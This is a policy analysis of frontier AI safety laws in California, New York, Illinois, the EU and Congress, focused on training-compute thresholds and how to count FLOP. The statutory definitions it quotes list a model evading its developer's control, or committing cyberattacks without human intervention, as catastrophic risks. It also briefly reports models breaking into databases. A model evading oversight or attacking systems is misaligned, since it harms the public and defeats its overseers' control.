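# Safety-testing standards for the largest AI models: setting a legal threshold, writing the testing duty and checking compliance

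## What frontier AI laws cover and where the rules stand

Frontier AI laws impose safety duties on companies that develop the largest general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains similar rules. The United States has no federal statute of this kind, though a bill is before Congress. Most of these measures define the models they cover by the computing power used to train them. Their main shared requirement is that the developer write down how it will control severe risks, publish the document and follow it.

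### Models, weights and release

A general-purpose model is one piece of software that can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing code, translating a contract or answering a question about chemistry. The US statutes call it a "foundation model" and set three conditions. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists them: the developer trained the model on a broad data set, designed it for generality of output, and can adapt it to a wide range of distinct tasks. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a product built on such a model.

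To train a model, the developer starts with a network of simple computing units whose settings, called weights, are close to random. The developer feeds the network huge quantities of text and other data, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, describes weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's units and so determine how an input becomes an output. Once training ends, the weights are for most purposes the model. Anyone who copies the file containing them can run the model, so nearly every frontier AI law addresses protecting weights from theft.

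Developers release models in two main ways. Some keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in questions, while others publish the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterward. Under California's statute, "deploying" a model means, in Gluck's summary, making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A developer's own staff may use a powerful model for months before deployment, so the California and New York laws also require the biggest companies to address the risks of internal use.

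Lawmakers measure the size of a model by its training compute, counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The usual American threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps every second a little over three years to reach. A compute threshold has three advantages. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a model must be capable to cause the harms at issue. Few companies can pay for training on this scale, so the threshold exempts small firms. Developers can also estimate the compute before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

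The risks look less speculative now than when the first of these rules appeared. CSIS reports that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) point to models that have exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into external databases.

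### How the lines arose

The US threshold of 10^26 FLOP comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model using more compute than that, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but state bills had already adopted the figure. CSIS traces the high thresholds in those bills to the order.

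The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and it requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. European authorities can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore falls under the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models but under none of the three state laws.

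California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models above 10^26 FLOP whose training cost more than $100 million. It was much stricter than anything that followed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers would have needed safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a full shutdown capability (the "kill switch") before they began training. They would also have had to hire independent auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the model's compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run. The bill would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Critics called the shutdown rule technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

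Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He asked instead for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and convened a group of experts to advise on them.

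That group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and evaluation of models by outside experts. Ziosi and colleagues see in it the first outline of an approach they call "trust but verify". Because companies hold most of the technical knowledge, the state lets them design their own risk management, but it requires them to disclose it and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. The approach is partly a response to uncertainty about which precautions work. Until that is known, a law that requires companies to disclose evidence may be more useful than one that fixes the precautions in advance.

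SB 53, also by Wiener, put this into statute when Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It dropped SB 1047's shutdown rule, duties before training and mandatory audits, gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, and lowered the maximum fine to $1 million per violation. But it kept the 10^26 threshold. Newsom had faulted SB 1047 a year earlier for choosing models by size, and SB 53 still does so, though it reserves the heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The weight of the duties therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the threshold. SB 53 partly addresses his objection by letting a state department recommend new definitions to the legislature as the technology changes.

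New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction within a year. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that replaced most of these terms with California's template. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and added a register of large developers. The act exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

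CSIS concludes from this history that the most demanding bills fail, while modest ones that stay close to what companies already do become law. Illinois's SB 315 fits this pattern less neatly because it follows the California template but restores the annual independent audit that both California and New York had dropped. The legislature sent the bill to the governor on 26 June 2026.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

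The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and many of their duties depend on that definition. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, summarizes its core as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute", through a single incident of a specified type, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

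Meeting either amount is enough. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would qualify even if it damaged nothing, but one that killed 40 and caused $900 million in damage would not, because it reaches neither amount. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion. The harm must also come from a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as a hundred thousand unrelated small frauds, whatever their total.

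The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft that would be a crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human intervention.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statutes require both one of these items and foreseeable harm on the stated scale, although short summaries sometimes list the items beside the casualty figure as if any one were enough. For example, a model that escapes its developer's control creates a catastrophic risk only if harm on that scale could foreseeably follow. The second item covers only conduct without human intervention, so it does not apply when a hacker directs the model at every step.

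The causation standard is fairly low. Gluck notes that New York's earlier text required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in it; the final wording has neither requirement. However, the definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material.

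The European concept of systemic risk is broader. According to CSIS, it includes large-scale manipulation, rights violations, infrastructure disruption and environmental harm, none of which necessarily involves deaths.

### What is in force, and when the rest begins

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Effective date | Line used | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Rescinded January 2025 | October 2023 | 10^26 FLOP | Report training and test results |
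| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million training cost | Build in full shutdown capability |
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow safety framework |
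| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 1 January 2027 | As California | Publish framework, register with state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | As California | Publish framework, undergo annual audits |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in House committee | None | 10^26 FLOP | Manage risks, accept outside review |

In December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in full operation. It requires large developers to have a public safety framework and every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report when it releases one. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's act takes partial effect the same day, when developers must file a statement of ownership with the state and follow the whistleblower rules. Its framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine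 is less clear about whether Illinois's transparency and incident reports start in 2027 or 2028.

The firm argues that the three laws together create a national standard in practice, because a company that sells a frontier model nationwide sells it in all three states. That is plausible for the requirements the laws share, but less so for audits, which only Illinois requires.

### The federal bill

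The federal government has put more effort into blocking state AI laws than into writing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the state laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. The administration has offered developers two voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 scheme lets them give the government early access to new models, and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal and external auditing that September.

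The FRONTIER Act would impose binding duties on developers of frontier AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that its drafters later split into separate bills. Developers would mainly have to publish information about their frontier models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the government would license (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, highlights the power the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce to suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic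 risk".

The bill's most contested clause concerns preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized".

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but coverage up to early December mentions neither. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

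Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress after the elections of 3 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn the preemption clause into a floor, so that federal law would override weaker state rules but not stronger ones. She has not released the full text. The roundup cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits, which would also set a federal floor. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, has won a House seat.

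Even so, a federal law is unlikely soon. Fifty-six senators are four short of the sixty needed to end a filibuster, and both majorities are well below the two-thirds needed to override a veto from a president who prefers that the industry police itself. Any statute will therefore need Republican votes, which may be harder to find the more protective the floor is. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in Congress on which core ideas belong in a final bill or whether it should preempt the states.

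Legislators writing the next federal or state law have three tasks. The first is to set a threshold that lets developers tell whether their models are covered and that will still make sense in a few years. The second is to write the testing duty, which the California and New York laws leave largely open. Gluck observes that neither explicitly requires any specific test. The third is to provide for compliance checks, which usually have to be done from outside the company and often without access to the model's weights.

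## Counting the computing power used to train a model

Most frontier AI laws start with a threshold measured in FLOP, but the state laws give little detail on how to calculate a model's total. The choice of which operations to count can decide whether a law applies to a model near the threshold, though it hardly matters for a model trained with five times that amount.

### Why lawmakers measure compute

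*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using training compute. The case rests on scaling laws. Researchers have found in experiments that as developers use more compute, a model's loss falls, meaning it makes smaller errors when it predicts text or other data. Models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage in the wrong hands, and people rely on them more widely, which makes any failure more harmful.

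Every step in this chain is approximate, and Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". Abilities can appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3: early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, but either way, nobody can tell from a FLOP count alone which dangerous abilities a model has.

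Counting training compute has practical advantages. Developers can estimate it in advance, so a law can require strong security from the first day of the training run. The calculation takes little work and doesn't require testing the model. The measure is also hard to manipulate. A developer might lower a model's score on a regulator's benchmark without making the model less useful, but halving the compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. Companies that rent out chips can help confirm the figure without seeing the developer's data or designs.

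Heim and Koessler also estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, which keeps small firms below a high threshold. Their estimates assume an optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip and leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter. A developer whose model crosses it should have to notify the regulator and evaluate the model, and the results should determine which precautions the model needs. They argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. They compare the threshold to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a count of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks.

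The argument works well for models that the threshold catches needlessly, because an evaluation can clear them. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that exceeds 10^25 FLOP may argue that it does not match the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. Models that the threshold misses are a harder problem, because no later stage examines them. Newsom raised this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. Heim and Koessler leave such models partly to other kinds of regulation. The AI Act addresses them more directly, through a power to designate models below the threshold.

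### The standard estimate

A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece of text. Engineers estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (mainly the weights) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a word or part of a word. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer ran 61 billion tokens through a model 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

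The 6 comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, because the computer must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of each layer. The two passes together take 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

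For a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost ten times the EU threshold and 4% below the American one. Suppose the developer then spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour successful attempts. This raises the total to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP and puts the model over California's threshold, although the second stage used only about 5% as much compute as the first.

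Some large models are sparse, meaning that they use only some of their parameters for each token. In the usual sparse design, called a "mixture of experts", a routing component sends each token through a small part of the network. N must then be the number of parameters active for each token. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active, training on the same 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU threshold.

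The Commission's guidelines offer the formula only for certain dense language models and define N as the total number of parameters. Applying it unchanged to this sparse model would overstate the compute tenfold. The guidelines also give a more general method, multiplying the number of passes by the operations in each pass. A statute should likewise refer to operations performed and leave formulas to guidance.

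The formula also omits the work of relating each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the training passages. In a standard language model, the fraction this adds is roughly the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token). With passages of 8,000 tokens and a width of 16,000, this adds about 4%, as large as the example's whole margin below 10^26. The Commission's test for ignoring this work compares the passage length with the number of parameters instead of the width, so any frontier model would pass, however long its passages.

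### Which operations count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first stage that gives a model its general abilities. Heim and Koessler think the law should also count only pre-training. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) usually adds only about 1% to the compute. The largest share they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting after each change would be a heavy burden.

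The burden is real, but the 1% figure describes practice up to 2024 and does not hold for any developer that invests heavily in reinforcement learning. A rule limited to pre-training would also give developers a reason to move work into later stages. Heim and Koessler themselves report that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would. They want evaluations to detect that gain, but evaluations can do so only for models already above the threshold.

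Legislators have mostly chosen the wider count. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, contained no such rule. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments of March 2026 removed the distillation test and both cost conditions and adopted California's definition almost word for word.

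At Heim and Koessler's prices, the cost of a training run reaches $100 million at about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. New York's first definition would therefore not have covered the model in the worked example, at 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, but the current one does.

The Commission's guidelines are the most detailed of these texts. They do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines list examples of what does and does not count.

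| Item | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Not stated | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not stated | Not stated | Counts, including discarded samples, unless the data are public |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Not stated | Not stated | Excluded |
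| Training the larger model used in distillation | Not stated | Separate test, based on cost | Excluded |
| Evaluations | Not stated | Not stated | Excluded |
| Recalculation to save memory | Not stated | Not stated | Excluded |
| Permitted error | None stated | None stated | 30% of the reported figure |

Synthetic data are text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating the data can take far more compute than the training itself. Suppose a dense model with 400 billion parameters generates 50 trillion tokens, and the developer uses the best 5 trillion to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens needs only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so it takes 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Training the smaller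 model takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total under the guidelines is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the EU threshold. If only the tokens that the developer kept counted, the total would be 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

Publishing the data would apparently have a larger effect. The guidelines exempt the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This is a good reason to exempt a company that finds the data online, but a poor reason to exempt the company that generated them, since it knows they are synthetic. Limiting the exemption to data generated by others would stop a company from excluding compute by publishing its own synthetic data.

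Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model may gain much of the larger model's ability while its own training compute stays far below any threshold. If the law added the larger model's training compute to the total, nearly every small model distilled from a frontier model would also count as a frontier model. The separate test in New York's first version was a reasonable compromise, but it could have been difficult to apply. An early text of the bill on the New York State Senate website defined distillation as producing a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", which a regulator could establish only by testing both models. Since the amendments, New York's law covers a distilled model only if its own training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

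California's wording leaves other questions open that could move the 400-billion-parameter example across the threshold. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at a task, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and the developer then trains it on those attempts, which takes 6. If the developer trains on every attempt, generating them uses a quarter of the compute, and it is unclear whether that quarter counts. Hardware faults can also force a developer to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat part of the run, and it is unclear whether the abandoned steps count, since they contribute nothing to the final weights. The same question applies to recalculation. Developers save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. At the extreme, this adds a second forward pass and raises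 the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Open question | Total if excluded | Total if included | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts in reinforcement learning | 9.98 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 | "including outputs the model generates for its own training" |
| Repeating 5% of the first run after faults | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^26 | "excluding steps whose results the developer discarded" |
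| Recalculating all intermediate results | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.28 × 10^26 | "excluding recalculation to save memory" |

The last two rows leave out reinforcement learning. The suggested wording follows the Commission's principle of counting what contributes to capability. Recalculation, for example, does not make the model more capable, and counting it would penalise developers for saving memory.

The federal FRONTIER Act copies California's counting rule but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". The bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its weights, that requires a new risk assessment. Releasing weights uses no training compute, so the term does not belong in a counting rule. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write criteria for the term, but using one term for counting compute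 and another for deployment changes would be simpler. The sponsors' print of 22 July 2026 also gives the threshold as "10✖26", which read literally is 260 operations. Writing "ten to the twenty-sixth power" would avoid the error.

### Estimates and the margin of error

The AI Act's rules apply before anyone knows the final count. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pre-training begins and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute throughout its life. California's definition similarly covers a developer that "intends to use" enough compute to cross the state's threshold.

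Developers may use any method the Commission's guidelines allow, including one based on chips and running time, if they judge the result accurate to within 30% and record their assumptions. Heim and Koessler think the exact method is not critical, because the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 30% error equals a little over two months of growth.

That is reassuring about the industry as a whole but not about a single model near the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, and the guidelines do not specify whether the reported figure or the upper end of the range decides the model's status. A law could require notification whenever the upper end exceeds the threshold and let the developer withdraw the notice if a better measurement falls below it. The figures also need enough precision, because at the two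 significant figures the Commission asks for, 9.98 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 both round to 1.0 × 10^26.

### When another company modifies the model

Suppose one company publishes the weights of the example model after using 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a second company adds the 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The model's total is again 1.01 × 10^26, but it is unclear whether either company is a frontier developer under California's law. The definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used more than 10^26 FLOP. However, the count for a frontier model includes the original training run, and the law doesn't specify who must have carried it out. If the first company's run counts toward the second company's total, the second company becomes a frontier developer after spending roughly $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices.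 Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law, which uses the same counting rule, applies to them.

Under the Commission's rule, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the second company's 5 × 10^24. SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold, treating a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. The Commission prefers a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It expects a modification of this size to change the model significantly, but cites no evidence for choosing a third over, say, a fifth.

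A modifier's obligations can also depend on whether it can find out or estimate the original model's training compute, which the developer may not have published. If it cannot, and the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning then exceeds the limit, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk.

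Under the one-third rule, a modified model can exceed the EU threshold without any company having to notify the Commission. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company uses another 2.5 × 10^24 to modify it. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, but the first company's own count is still 8 × 10^24. The second company has no developer's duties because its modification used less than a third of the original computing power. The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative and could still designate the model, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

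A law could remove most of these problems by requiring any company that releases a model's weights to state how much compute was used to train it. Each later developer would add its own compute to that figure, and the developer whose work took the total past the threshold would have to notify the regulator. To keep the burden proportionate, the law could limit that company's duties to the effects of its own changes. The AI Act already does this for technical documentation, since anyone who modifies a model only has to add information about their changes to the existing documentation.

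## Keeping a compute threshold up to date

A compute threshold fixed in a statute goes out of date in two opposite ways. Developers train larger models every year, so the threshold covers more of them. They also learn to get more capability from each operation, so new models below the threshold can match older models above it. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

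### The growing number of covered models

By the end of 2023, four known models had exceeded the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025, about 30 had, and two had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. These figures come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which also forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028.

The paper first estimates that the total computing power companies use for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of two others: the 6.3-fold yearly growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023, and an outside forecast of 3.4-fold growth based on chip supply, chip efficiency and the share of chips working on AI. The forecast gets three times the weight of the historical rate, a choice the paper calls subjective. The paper then assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026,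 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

The last step divides the training share among models of different sizes. In past years, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest, and Kumar and Manning assume this pattern will hold. They vary the largest model's share of the year's training compute from 5% to 50%, then draw models at random until the compute is used up. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a median and a range that contains 90% of the results.

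| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP, total by end of year | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

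Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 through 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. They regard this as considerable evidence for the method, but they chose its settings using data from those same years. The result for 2024 is more persuasive because they left out that year's data, except for the size of its largest model. The method estimated 23 models above 10^25, and the actual count was 24.

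The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's median of 24, but some agreement is inevitable because both forecasts use Epoch's database.

Actual counts are less helpful. An undated list from Epoch AI has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. The list probably dates from soon after April 2025, because its count is so close to the figure for that month, so it can't be used to test the forecast for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The median forecast for the whole year is 32 new models.

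When a developer publishes no technical details, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. This method assumes that capability rises with compute, so the estimate may be badly wrong for an unusually efficient model.

These numbers may overstate how many models are regulated, because some models never reach the European or American market and the AI Act may not cover image and video generators. They may also understate it, because the database omits obscure models and companies that modify a covered model can acquire duties of their own. The forecasts also count models, while many duties in the state laws fall on developers. For example, a company that releases its sixth frontier model needs a new transparency report but can keep its existing safety framework.

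### What a fixed threshold misses

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute would, which is a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. The estimate is a few years old, and such figures depend heavily on which test of performance researchers use.

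Suppose that methods improve threefold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will then take a ninth as much in two years:

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing cost falls from $70 million to about $8 million, even if chips get no cheaper. The new model is as capable as today's covered model but is far below the American threshold and barely above the European one. This result is sensitive to the rate of yearly gains. With twofold gains, the same capability takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, and with fivefold gains it takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

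A single advance can reduce the compute needed by more than the average. *Beyond FLOPs*, a critique by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, cites a Google DeepMind design called Griffin. It performed about as well as standard language models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, that means less than a sixth of the compute.

By the same calculation, legislators would have to lower the American threshold to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 to keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^26 FLOP today. To keep pace with training runs that grow fourfold a year, they would instead have to raise it to 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 144 times the lower figure. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, the lower threshold would cover slightly fewer than 165 models and the higher one fewer than 27.

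Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the law. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen is no safer because larger models exist, so a law aimed at that ability should lower its threshold as smaller training runs become able to produce it. A law meant to examine abilities that no model has shown before can cover only the largest runs and raise its threshold as those runs grow.

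Even among the newest models, more training compute no longer reliably means a better model. In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months before GPT-5.

Such cases arise partly because developers now put more computing power into running models. A model can often solve a harder problem if it reasons for longer before answering, or makes many attempts and keeps the best. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), one model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to do a task in a single pass, while a model trained with only 10^24 FLOP might manage the same task by using more computing power when it runs. Neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in the former US executive order counts the computing power used to run a model.

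It is unclear how far computing power has already shifted from training AI models to using them. Kumar and Manning rely on an outside forecast that training will fall from about 40% of AI computing in 2024 to 20% by the end of 2027. They also cite an Epoch AI model in which training's share falls from 90% in 2024 to 70% in 2028.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company that builds language models, disputes both the link between compute and capability and the link between capability and risk. Better data, new designs and later refinement can all improve a model without much extra compute. As evidence, the paper lists small models that outperform large ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms Falcon with 180 billion.

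That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. The smaller model would use as much training compute as the larger one if it were trained on 22.5 times as many tokens. A fair test would compare models by total training FLOP.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written after Newsom's veto of SB 1047, argues that the most capable language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Regulators worried about abilities that no model yet has should therefore look for them first in the largest models. If tests at one scale find nothing dangerous, the regulator can raise the threshold and wait for the next generation. GPT-5 weakens the claim that the pattern has been consistent, but it does not show that a small developer could reach the frontier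 cheaply.

On the second link, Cohere objects that risk depends on where people use a model, what data it learned from and how well its developer made it safe. The paper compares using a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, whether the current runs to a refrigerator or a bare wire. Transformer concedes much of this. It rejects compute thresholds for dealing with racial bias or fake sexual images, and would restrict a model only if tests found a dangerous ability. The objection therefore has more force against the EU's broad idea of systemic risk than against the state laws, which deal with mass casualties and very large losses.

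*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, raises the objection that is hardest to answer. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will come to cover start-ups, so legislators will have to raise it. But developers also become more efficient, so a higher threshold will miss small models with abilities that once seemed to require a very large one. Ball notes that 18 months after GPT-4 appeared, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

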